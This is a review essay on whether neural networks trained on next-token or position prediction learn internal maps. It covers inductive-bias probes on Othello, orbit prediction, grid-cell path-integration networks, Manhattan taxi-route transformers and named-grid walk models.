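Pretraining lowered D-IB in every architecture, and the untrained transformer beat the pretrained one on both scores. Taken alone, these results would suggest that learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer less likely to generalise based on the board state.

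The last column suggests the opposite. It shows how accurately the networks learned to judge which player had more discs, which depends on the board. Pretraining helped all five architectures, the transformer most. It also helped them all on two similar tasks, about the balance of discs between the halves of the board and along its edges.

The researchers report the sizes of the correlations between the probe's scores and performance on these tasks (0.46 to 0.97), but not their signs. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). The simple recurrent network ranks first among the pretrained networks on this ratio, as calculated from the table, although it did worst on all three tasks. The Othello scores are therefore a doubtful guide to what a network has learned about the board.

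The evidence for grouping by legal moves is stronger in Othello than on the pads. D-IB was between 0.458 and 0.553 for different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.610 to 0.798 for boards with different legal moves. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, and incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that squares irrelevant to the next move are harder to decode.

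### Orbits, and a reply

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). When they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions were poor. They then searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces and got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple model given the true state.

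Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute this failure partly to how the transformer's input was tokenized. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. In the released network, a linear probe of the token codes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86.

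Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead, using simpler orbits. What they could decode depended on how many past positions a network could see:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They conclude that a network given a long history fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler would have, while one given only two positions computes forces, as Newton would have. The networks given the longer history also predicted more accurately. A network can thus fail a test for one description of a system because it has learned another that predicts as well or better.

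This reply doesn't refute the original finding, because linear probes don't show how a network would generalise to a new task. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can find only what the researcher knows to look for.

### What fine-tuning measures

A network can represent its position without readily reusing it. Fine-tuning on a few examples favours whatever features change the output most easily, which might be the last few calls rather than the count. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this concern with a mathematical analysis of a very simple type of network, in which generalisation after fine-tuning depends on the initialisation, particularly the relative size of the weights in different layers. Two networks could therefore hold the same information about position and still score differently on the probe.

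The scores also depend on how the network is fine-tuned. With 10 labelled Othello examples, the pretrained LSTM had an R-IB of 0.750 and a D-IB of 0.374. When the same pretrained network was fine-tuned on 500 examples for the same number of steps, its R-IB was 0.483 and its D-IB was 0.832.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that fine-tuning may only add "thin wrappers" around what a network learned in pretraining. If that is right, the LSTM can't have learned to count from 100 labelled sequences, and its large advantage over the untrained version on five pads must come from next-token prediction. A low score could mean that the network doesn't track the pad, or that it does but fine-tuning didn't make use of that information.

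Vafa and colleagues chose this test partly because ordinary probes can't show which of several decodable states a network uses. These probes are also sensitive to the format a network stores the state in. Vafa and colleagues' version for pads and boards isn't tied to a format in the same way, because it only checks whether two sequences lead to the same state.

For the same reason, it can't reveal an origin. A network could number the pads from the left end, the right end or the middle without changing which sequences end on the same pad. Fitting an ordinary probe to the LSTM before fine-tuning, and to an untrained copy, would show whether the count is already there for fine-tuning to reuse. Finding where the network counts from would take an intervention or a row whose ends can move.

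## Navigation networks trained on positions or on sensations

Neuroscientists have trained many recurrent networks on the movements of a simulated animal around a room. Most of these networks learn to output the animal's position, or a code for it, and are given the correct answer during training. Others learn to predict what the animal will sense next. Only the second task resembles next-token prediction, though writers often cite both groups as evidence that learning to predict produces a map.

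### Grid cells and place cells

Much of this work tries to explain place cells and grid cells in the brain. A place cell is active in one or a few parts of a room, while a grid cell is active at many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of 20 years of research, concludes that animals use grid cells for path integration. As evidence, it cites a genetic change that disrupts grid cells but spares other spatial cells, and makes animals worse at path integration.

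Grid cells come in modules, groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other. Within a module, the active cell and the animal's movement determine which cell should be active next, so the module is easy to update as the animal moves. A single module can't distinguish places one lattice spacing apart, because its pattern repeats, but several modules with different spacings can do so together.

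For example, suppose that 12 places in a row are numbered 0 to 11, and that one module repeats every three places and another every four. Place 7 then has the code (1, 3), its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Together, the modules need only seven cells to give each of the 12 places a different code. A step to the right adds 1 to both remainders, and the first returns to 0 when it reaches 3, the second when it reaches 4.

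The code also gives the displacement from one place to another. Subtracting the code for place 2 from the code for place 7 gives (−1, 1), which becomes (2, 1) once the first number wraps around. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 5, the distance between the two places. This difference doesn't depend on the origin, as with the rotated vectors in *MapFormers*, so finding a grid code in a network wouldn't show that the network relies on a particular origin.

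### Networks trained to output their position

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 units to output a walker's x and y coordinates, given only the walker's speed and direction at each step. Some units became active at regularly spaced places, although in a square room these places formed a rectangular lattice instead of a hexagonal one. Other units responded along a wall or in parallel bands. The grid-like units appeared only when the researchers added noise, often set the speed to zero, and penalised high activity.

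In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained an LSTM on simulated paths in a square room 2.2 metres wide. The LSTM received the starting position and then only velocities, and was trained to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. The network had a layer of 512 units between the LSTM and its outputs, and the researchers randomly silenced half of these units at each training step. After training, 129 of the 512 units (25%) resembled grid cells. None did when the researchers trained the network without this silencing.

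After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's average error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Always guessing the centre of the room would give an average error of about 84 cm if all positions were equally likely. The researchers read the position from the network's own outputs, and in the untrained network the weights leading to those outputs were untrained too. A probe fitted to the untrained LSTM's activity might have done much better than 91 cm, so that figure is not a suitable baseline for judging a probe.

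Banino and colleagues also showed that an agent could use the code. They connected the layer with grid-like units to a second network, which controlled the agent's movements. This controller received the layer's current activity and the activity the layer had when the agent last reached a goal. When the researchers replaced this stored activity with the layer's activity at a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, even though it contained no goal. This is direct evidence that the agent uses the position code to navigate, but the researchers had trained the code on positions.

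In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found hexagonal grid-like units in recurrent networks whose units could not have negative activity. They trained the networks to produce a place code with a "surround", in which each simulated place cell responds positively near its preferred place and negatively in a ring around it. They explain the hexagonal lattice with a theory of how regular patterns form.

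### Do grid-like units show path integration?

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argue that grid-like units result from design choices rather than from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, targets and training settings. Most could locate the walker to within 10 cm, but few had any grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit above the threshold to count.

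Whether grid-like units appeared depended mostly on the training target. They did not appear when the networks learned coordinates or simple bell-shaped place codes. They appeared with one form of place code with a surround, but modest changes to its width could make them disappear. The width also determined the grid's spacing, which was therefore not a prediction of the model. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several fields and a range of sizes, as in real brains, the networks still located the walker accurately but had no grid-like units.

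The result for coordinates seems to conflict with Cueva and Wei's. This may be because Cueva and Wei found a penalty on activity necessary, and the search settings Schaeffer and colleagues list do not include one.

*When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022) disputes the claim that grid-like units are fragile and reassesses the evidence for it in light of earlier theory. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) repeats that networks trained to integrate paths almost always learn to do so but almost never develop grid-like units unless researchers insert them by other means.

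Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the need for particular settings a fatal objection, since the brain could use those settings. They consider it a more serious problem that a plain bell shape fits real place cells better than the code with a surround does. They still conclude that networks required to integrate paths, encode position and keep their activity low and non-negative robustly learn grid cells, although the exact set of constraints is unclear.

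Both sides agree that the networks can integrate paths, but the grid-like units that started the dispute are a poor test of whether a network does so. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a network that finds its way by vision and has no memory, so it can't add up past movements. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, describe a recurrent network that integrates paths with place-like and border-like units but no grid-like ones. Other networks have grid-like units but don't need them for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington explain that other units in these networks integrate paths, with separate groups adding up movement along different directions.

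Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also show, in *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation*, that accuracy and grid-like units need not go together. They trained five small recurrent modules to turn velocities into a place code. Four used spikes, the brief all-or-nothing signals of real neurons. The relative errors below follow from the percentage differences they report.

| Module | Error, relative to the basic spiking module | Grid-like units |
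|---|---|---|
| Basic spiking | 100% | none |
| Spiking, with learned thresholds | 51% | clear grids |
| Spiking, with graded signals added | 46% | none |
| Conventional, without spikes | 40% | square grids |
| Spiking, with both additions | 32% | clear grids |

The most accurate module had clear grids, but the module with graded signals and no grids was more accurate than the one with learned thresholds.

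### What a position target supplies

The networks trained on positions show that a recurrent network can keep a running total of its movements. They don't show that next-token prediction would lead it to do so, because their training directly penalises every error in position. Position is decodable from their output by design. The letter-predicting network never receives the correct position, and tracking position is useful to it only if that helps it predict letters.

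The training target also determines the origin. If the target coordinates are measured from the centre of the room, the network must learn to output positions relative to the centre. If researchers moved the origin to a corner, the network would learn to output different numbers for the same paths. Its outputs therefore can't show which reference frame it would learn if training didn't supply one.

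The word "prediction" can obscure this difference. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an LSTM receives past velocities and predicts an agent's future pose, meaning its position and orientation. Fang and colleagues call this self-supervised learning without explicit spatial supervision, but the pose is itself spatial information. They also argue that the network uses its grid-like units to integrate paths, because the units became more grid-like as the error fell. This claim calls for caution, because grid-likeness and accuracy could improve together during training without depending on each other, and some networks can integrate paths without their grid-like units.

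In *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks with cross-entropy, the same loss function used to train language models. The task still differed from a language model's because the target was a place code computed from the true position.

| Network | Input | Training target | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
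| Cueva and Wei | speed and direction | coordinates | usually the centre of the room |
| Banino and colleagues, first network | velocities | place and head-direction codes | supplied |
| Zhang and colleagues | velocities | place code | supplied |
| Pettersen and colleagues | velocities and a label for the room | coordinates, decoded from place-like units | not supplied |

### How errors build up and how walls correct them

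A network that only adds up movements can't correct its mistakes, so an error at one step carries over to all later position estimates. If the errors at different steps are independent, average to zero, and each have a mean square of e², the mean squared error after n steps is n × e². The typical position error therefore grows with the square root of n, doubling when the number of steps quadruples.

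Cueva and Wei found that the squared error in their network's position estimate grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps while the walker stayed away from the walls. The error fell after the walker reached a wall, and more contacts reduced it further. The average error remained stable on paths at least 10,000 times as long as the 500-step training paths.

The network received no visual or tactile input from the walls. In the simulation, a walker about to cross a wall keeps picking new directions until one keeps it inside, so movements near a wall follow a different pattern from those elsewhere. The network evidently learned to use this pattern as a landmark. The ends of the frog's row of lily pads can also serve as landmarks.

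A network can even use walls to find its position when it isn't told where it started. Pettersen and colleagues trained their network in six differently shaped rooms without giving it its starting position. The error was highest at first and fell as the network explored. A running total of its movements could have given only the displacement from the unknown start, so the network must have used the shape of the room to work out where it was. It therefore measured position from a point in the room, as the training target required, and not from the start of the path.

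Changes to the network itself can also reduce drift. Zhang and colleagues added a "leak" that makes the activity change more slowly:

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − α) rₜ + α φ(W rₜ + U vₜ)

Here r is the network's activity, v is the velocity, W and U are learned weights, and φ is a function that sets negative values to zero. With α = 1 there is no leak, and the equation describes an ordinary recurrent network. With α = 0.1, each unit directly retains 90% of its previous activity at every step.

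They report that networks with a leak estimated position more accurately and were more stable when the velocities were noisy. They attribute this to the leak filtering out rapid fluctuations. The leak alone can't store a position for long. With α = 0.1, only 12% of a unit's activity would remain after 20 steps, so the recurrent weights still have to maintain the running total.

### Predicting the next view

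Networks that predict sensations are not given the correct positions during training, but they may not need to integrate paths. Suppose a corridor has four places with red, green, blue and yellow walls, in that order. A step to the right from green always leads to blue. If the corridor stays the same throughout training, the network can store such transitions in its weights and predict every view without remembering anything. A probe would still decode its position perfectly, because each colour identifies one place.

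If the colours are red, green, red and blue, a step to the right from red can lead to green or blue, so the network needs some memory. It does not necessarily need a running total, because remembering the previous view and step is enough. If it reached red by moving right from green, it is at the third place, and if it moved left from green, it is at the first. Researchers call repeated views aliasing. Aliasing makes memory useful, but a few steps of memory may be enough, as on the grid of letters.

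Yu and colleagues studied a network that predicts the next image in three simulated environments: one with many similar views, an indoor scene that changed over time, and a landscape with a forest, a cave and a river. A separate module added up velocities, and training pushed the internal state of their main image predictor to follow the module's trajectory. The predictor did not receive movement as an ordinary input.

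This built-in guidance lowered the error of the positions decoded from the image predictor by 14.1% in the environment with similar views, 5.1% in the indoor scene and 16.0% in the landscape. It also reduced the error in predicting the next image in all three, by 41.8% in the environment with similar views. The views alone therefore left room for improvement, most clearly where many looked alike. These percentages only compare the predictor with and without guidance, so an input-only baseline is still needed.

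The gains also do not show that position emerges from predicting images, because Yu and colleagues had pretrained the path-integration module to output a place code, which the image predictor then learned to follow. Positions entered the training indirectly, through the module.

They also tried supplying plain velocities and using a conventional path-integration module without spikes. Both improved the prediction of the next image but reduced the error in decoded position only in some environments. A network can therefore get better at predicting what comes next without representing its absolute position more accurately.

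The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (2020), a model of the hippocampus and nearby cortex by Whittington and colleagues, also predicts sensory observations from movements. Dorrell and Whittington note that parts of the model learned to integrate paths and developed hexagonal grid cells, but that its designers built in the division into modules. The model is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary GRU or LSTM would learn from prediction. In Thorat and colleagues' Glimpse Prediction Network, which predicts parts of photographs across eye movements, the typical layout of a photograph can serve as a landmark.

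### Removing the observations

Removing the landmarks is the most direct way to distinguish path integration from the use of landmarks. An experimenter would let the network explore normally, then replace its observations with blanks while the movements continue, and decode its position after every step. If the network got its position from the current view, the decoded position would become unreliable at the first blank, but if it integrates its movements, the error should start small and grow with the length of the path.

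Growth in the error is not enough to show that a network keeps updating its position estimate. A network could store the place of its last observation and stop updating, and on a random walk its distance from that place would also grow with the square root of the number of steps. Straight paths separate the two cases much more clearly. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for three idealised networks, with each step one unit long and no walls.

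| | 25 random steps | 100 random steps | 25 steps straight ahead | 100 steps straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the last known position | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| Integrates, with an independent error of 0.1 per step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrates, but underestimates each step by 5% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 5 |

The test needs both kinds of path because the third network's errors largely cancel when it changes direction often but add up on a straight path. In a real room, the error can't keep growing, so the experimenter should also compare the network's error with that of always guessing the same position, as Cueva and Wei did.

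Their results also show that blank observations don't remove every landmark. If the walker turns whenever it reaches a wall, its movements still reveal information about its location. Test paths should therefore stay away from the walls or follow a pattern that is equally likely anywhere in the room.

A network that can integrate paths may still fail the test if it has never received a blank, because the input is unfamiliar. Including blanks in training would solve this problem but would also add a new training pressure to integrate paths. Training one network with blanks and another without would help separate the two effects. If only the first passed, the ability would depend on the blanks and not on ordinary prediction.

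Banino and colleagues trained their navigating agent in conditions close to this. Its path-integration network received noisy velocities, plus position signals derived from vision on only 5% of steps. Its average error after 15 seconds was 12 cm, down from 88 cm before training. The network could evidently track position between visual signals, but its training target was still position.

A version of the test for the letter-predicting network would need no probe. After the network had learned a scene, the experimenter could replace the letters with blanks for several jumps and check whether it still predicted the right letter at the next destination. Some letters are close together, so even small errors in position would eventually lead to wrong predictions. Plotting accuracy against the number of blanked jumps would show how long the network can use its movements to find remembered letters,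 although a network with an egocentric map could pass this test too.

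## Street maps and grids with named places

The networks in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* received moves but no place names. Two other studies mix directions with names. In one, each sequence begins with the origin and destination of a taxi ride, and in the other, a name follows every step of a walk. Both studies trained transformers, not recurrent networks, so they can't show what a recurrent network would carry forward in its fixed-size hidden state. But they compare random walks with goal-directed routes as training data, and they test whether a network that encodes its position also behaves as if it had a coherent map.

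### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A sequence names the origin and destination, then lists the turns and finishes with an end marker. The network never receives the names of the intersections in between. It couldn't find them just by adding up displacements, because "north" covers a different distance from each intersection, so it also needs a map in its weights that gives the next intersection for each turn.

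The researchers trained networks on three kinds of routes:

| Training routes | How the researchers made them | Sequences | Tokens | Network size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | The same, after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
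| Random walks | Random legal turns from a random start | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. Intersections have a median of two exits, so a random choice among the eight directions would be legal about a quarter of the time. A linear probe of the last layer identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network. When the network trained on shortest paths was given origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

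### A theorem about places and continuations

Vafa and colleagues based two stricter tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about the sequences a simple machine can accept. In the smallest machine for a given set of legal sequences, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. So for any two different states, some continuation is legal from only one of them.

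A town with four junctions at the corners of a square illustrates this:

| Junction | Corner | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | north-west | south to C |
| B | north-east | south to D |
| C | south-west | north to A, east to D |
| D | south-east | north to B, west to C |

"South" is the only legal move at both A and B, so the next move can't distinguish them. A sequence of two moves can, because "south, east" is legal from A but not from B, where it leads to D and no street runs east. The next move is enough to distinguish every other pair, so a correct map of the town needs four places. If no continuation separated A from B, a map that merged them would describe the legal routes just as well.

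The theorem also determines when two histories should count as the same. "North, south, east" and "east, north, south" both lead from C to D, so exactly the same moves are legal after both. A network with a correct map should therefore give the same answer after either route.

### The two tests and their scores

In the taxi data, a state is the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million combinations. The compression test takes two routes of equal length that lead to the same state. The researchers generate 30 complete continuations after one route, using only moves that the network gives a probability above 1%. They then check that each of those moves also has a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair fails the test if any move does not meet this threshold.

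The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states. A continuation separates one state from another if it is legal from the first and first becomes illegal from the second at its last move. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the route to the first state but not after the route to the second. Precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that really separate the two states. In the small town, the only continuations of up to five moves that separate A from B are "south, east" and "south, north, south, east". A network that accepted the shorter one only after the route to A, but accepted the longer one after both routes, would have a recall of 1/2.

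| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks trained on shortest paths failed both tests. The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. It scored 100% when only the next move after each route was compared, so its failures appeared only in longer continuations.

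Rare errors can produce a compression score of 0.50, so the score doesn't mean that half of the network's map is wrong. If continuations average 50 moves, the test checks 1,500 moves for each pair of routes. Assuming failures are independent, a network that fails on about one move in 2,200 would then pass half the time. A failure can also be slight, such as a move with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other.

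Lowering the threshold to 0.01% raised the random-walk network's compression score to 0.79 and left its distinction scores at 1.00 and 0.97. Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the networks has a coherent world model at any threshold, but the random-walk network comes fairly close to having one at 0.01%. The networks trained on shortest paths had low distinction scores at every threshold.

The test routes may favour the random-walk network because they are also random walks. The other two networks were therefore tested on wandering routes unlike their training data. Discarding routes that contain a move to which the network assigns a very low probability removes only the most unfamiliar ones.

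### Impossible streets and detours

To make the errors visible, the researchers generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and tried to draw a map consistent with them. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds real streets wherever it can. When a route includes an impossible turn, the algorithm adds whichever false street lets the route continue longest. The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

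About 20% of that network's routes were invalid in this test. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and changed one street label in the same share of them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's map was. The network's errors therefore distorted the map more than isolated errors did, possibly because a wrong turn also affects the moves that follow it.

The detour test replaces some of the network's chosen turns with other legal turns. Vafa and colleagues report the share of routes that remained valid when the replacement turns were random:

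| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The random-walk network could handle frequent detours. When the researchers instead chose the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, 93% of its routes remained valid at a detour rate of 50%, and 51% at a rate of 75%.

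The collapse of the other two networks suggests that their decodable position might not come from tracking moves. The shortest route between two places is normally fixed, so a network could work out the route from the two names and then count steps along it. A probe would decode its position accurately on ordinary routes, but after a detour the network would continue with turns from the original route. Applying the probe just after a detour would show whether the network encodes the true intersection or the one it would have reached on the original route.

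### A second look at the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activity and concluded that it has a highly accurate internal map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy on held-out data whether the taxi was there, using the activity of layer 18. Each intersection has its own direction in the network's activity, which identifies it on any route.

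They also changed these labels to encode an intersection next to the destination, and the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. That criterion is lenient, but the result shows that the network uses the position a probe decodes. In another experiment, they inserted the label for an intersection and then gave the network a legal turn. The label for the correct next intersection increased more than any other for 76.6% of streets.

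The network seems to update a stored position with each move, even though a transformer could recompute it from the earlier moves. Erasing the network's activity at earlier steps made the current intersection harder to decode, while erasing the earlier moves did not. A separate signal encodes the direction of the destination. Removing this signal left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder for the network to reach.

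Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the way the network stores its map. The network has to fit labels for more than 4,500 intersections into a space of 1,600 dimensions, so the labels can't all be at right angles to each other, and activating one partly activates others. This usually doesn't matter because the signal for the true intersection is strong enough. But the signal weakens on long rides that are still far from the destination, which are rare in the training data, and the network may then predict a turn that is legal only at some other intersection. Removing the interfering activity reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

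Intersections with the same legal turns have similar labels, so confusing them often does no immediate harm. The taxi network can then use the earlier positions to correct the error before it leads to an illegal turn. Networks trained on lily pads and Othello boards also confused states with the same legal moves more often than other states, according to the inductive bias probe.

The same researchers repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes. The network failed on 94 of them, but the probe identified the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair. Moving the destination farther away, without changing the two routes, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. The test result therefore depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is, and a failure doesn't show that the network represented its location incorrectly when the continuation began.

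These findings explain the failures, but the network's behaviour is still incoherent because its routes include impossible streets. An accurate map in layer 18 would not help a user who needs directions. However, the findings weaken the inference from bad routes to a bad map. There is now good evidence that position can be decoded from this network and that the network uses it. Its labels also refer to fixed places on the map rather than places relative to the taxi, although this is easier to learn for one unchanging city than for a new scene in every sequence.

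### Grids with new names each time

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 transformers with 124 million parameters on 4 × 4 grids whose places had new two-letter names in every sequence, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". A network couldn't memorise where each name was, so it had to learn each arrangement from the sequence.

Their "Foraging Model" learned to predict random walks of 120 steps. Two other networks learned to produce the shortest path between two named places after reading a walk around the grid. The first read walks that visited each of the 16 places exactly once. The second was a copy of the first that the researchers trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps. Only the shortest path counted towards its loss, so it never learned to predict the walks.

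| | Random-walk network | Shortest-path network | Shortest-path network, further trained with random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on 5 × 5 grids | 98.3% of next steps correct | 3.6% of paths between opposite edges correct | 42.2% of paths correct on average |
| Arrangement of places in its activity | Clear grid in the middle layers | Mirror-image places nearly identical | Noisy grid |
| Reliance on earlier direction tokens | None from layer 8 | Through all layers | Through all layers |

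The percentages in the top row aren't directly comparable, because predicting one step is easier than producing a whole path. The differences in the networks' activity are more informative. A linear probe recovered a place's x and y coordinates from the random-walk network with an R² of 0.15 in layer 1, rising to about 0.93 in layer 8. The names are arbitrary, so they can't explain this. The latest direction gives a little information about position, because a step east can't end in the western column, but in a long random walk it would give an R² of only about 0.12.

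If the walks start at random places, these coordinates must be measured from the edges of the grid. The network never receives its starting coordinates, so it has to infer them from the moves that occur at each place. A recurrent network would have the same information, but a transformer like GPT-2 stores it differently. An egocentric map requires shifting the record of every visited place after each move, and a transformer can't do this because later tokens can't change its activity at earlier ones. It can only compute relative positions afresh. Fixed coordinates in this network are therefore weak evidence about what a recurrent network would learn.

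### What a repeated name can explain

Except by a lucky guess, the random-walk network can correctly predict only the names of places it has already visited, so it may find those names without using coordinates. A cache of past transitions that also works in reverse could predict any step that retraces an earlier one. A 4 × 4 grid has only 24 connections, so after 30 steps well over half of the steps retrace an earlier one, and nearly all do by the end of the walk. The 98.3% accuracy on larger grids therefore can't establish that the network uses a map.

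Its accuracy also varied with the length of the walk, from 100% after two or three steps to 71% around 11 steps and back to more than 96% beyond 30. Early in the walk, the network favoured reversing its last move, but this preference faded. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret the dip as a transition from this simple rule to a map.

But a perfect predictor would also favour reversal early on. Suppose a walk starts anywhere on the grid with equal probability, chooses evenly among the legal moves, and begins with a step east. The best prediction for the next move is 34% west, 23% north, 23% south and 21% east. West is the most likely because it is certainly legal, while an edge may block the other moves. As the walk reveals the edges, the best prediction becomes more even across the legal moves. Around 11 steps into the walk, the preference for reversing may be too weak to guide the network's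 choice, while many names and edges are still unknown. The dip could therefore come from missing information, without a change in the network's method.

Loops provide better evidence that the network combines its moves. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the correct answer is "aa". The step from "dd" to "aa" hasn't occurred in either direction, so the network can't retrieve it. But it could get the answer by copying the first name in the sequence. The network scored 100% on the test in which it returned to the start after visiting every place, but copying the first name would solve that test too.

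The experiment with direction tokens counts against such a rule. Baumgartner and colleagues erased the activity of all earlier direction tokens at the input to a chosen layer, but kept every name and the final direction. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was close to zero when they erased this activity in the early layers, so the network needed the directions as well as the names. Accuracy was 100% when they erased it at layer 8 or later. For two-step loops, accuracy reached 100% by layer 2, and attention heads in layer 1 attended to the previous name, which is enough to reverse a move.

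The researchers conclude that by layer 8 the network has combined the directions into a self-sufficient map. But the network might already have found the answer by then and stored it at the final direction token, which they left intact. Changing a place's coordinates at layer 8 and checking whether the network then predicts a different name would help distinguish these explanations. A loop that returns to a place named in the middle of the sequence would also be a better test. After "aa NORTH bb NORTH cc WEST dd SOUTH ee EAST", the answer is "bb", which is neither the first name nor the second-to-last.

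### Random walks against shortest paths

Both studies found that random walks produced better maps than goal-directed routes. In the taxi study, the amount of training doesn't explain the difference between the two large networks. The one trained on noisy shortest paths processed about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network. But the random walks included three times as many different sequences and probably covered more combinations of place and destination.

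They also contained wrong turns, loops and many routes to the same place. A network trained on them must predict legal turns after all of these, but training on shortest paths never requires this. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a transformer trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

The grid study is a less direct comparison because the task changed along with the data. The network that received random walks only as background for planning still relied on the direction tokens in every layer. Having random walks in the input may therefore not be enough, and the network may need to predict each step of the walk to benefit.

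### Changing the training objective

Some researchers have tried to improve the map by changing the training objective. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained transformers on the shortest-path taxi data to predict up to eight future tokens at once. Their full method also trains the network to predict its own later activity.

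| Shortest-path taxi data | Next token only | Eight tokens, full method |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection decoded | 0.926 | 0.967 |
| Similarity of activity after two routes to the same state | 0.693 | 0.851 |
| Compression | 0.108 | 0.143 |
| Distinction precision | 0.357 | 0.285 |
| Valid routes with 1% detours | 0.692 | 0.733 |

The network's activity after different routes to the same state became much more similar, but its behaviour improved only slightly and distinction precision fell. The earlier, larger network trained on random walks had a compression score of 0.50 and produced valid routes 99% of the time with as many detours. Zhong and colleagues therefore offer at most a partial fix.

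*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proposes a related method, in which a small extra network learns to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next token. If both this prediction and the next-token prediction are perfect, the hidden state must be a belief state. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this in a transformer.

Another change is to hide the names of intermediate places. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds with 1,024 states, whose actions obeyed a rule such as "right undoes left". They trained networks on 95% of the transitions and tested them on other transitions that followed from the rule. For example, if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, then "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2.

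When the networks could read each intermediate state, all of them (transformers, GRUs, LSTMs and state-space models) learned the training transitions perfectly but did no better than chance on unseen ones. The researchers then trained them on the same paths but gave them only the starting state and the actions, so they had to work out the intermediate states themselves. With paths of just two actions, average accuracy on unseen transitions rose to 96% for rules about reversing, reordering and combining actions. Neither method taught the networks that repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

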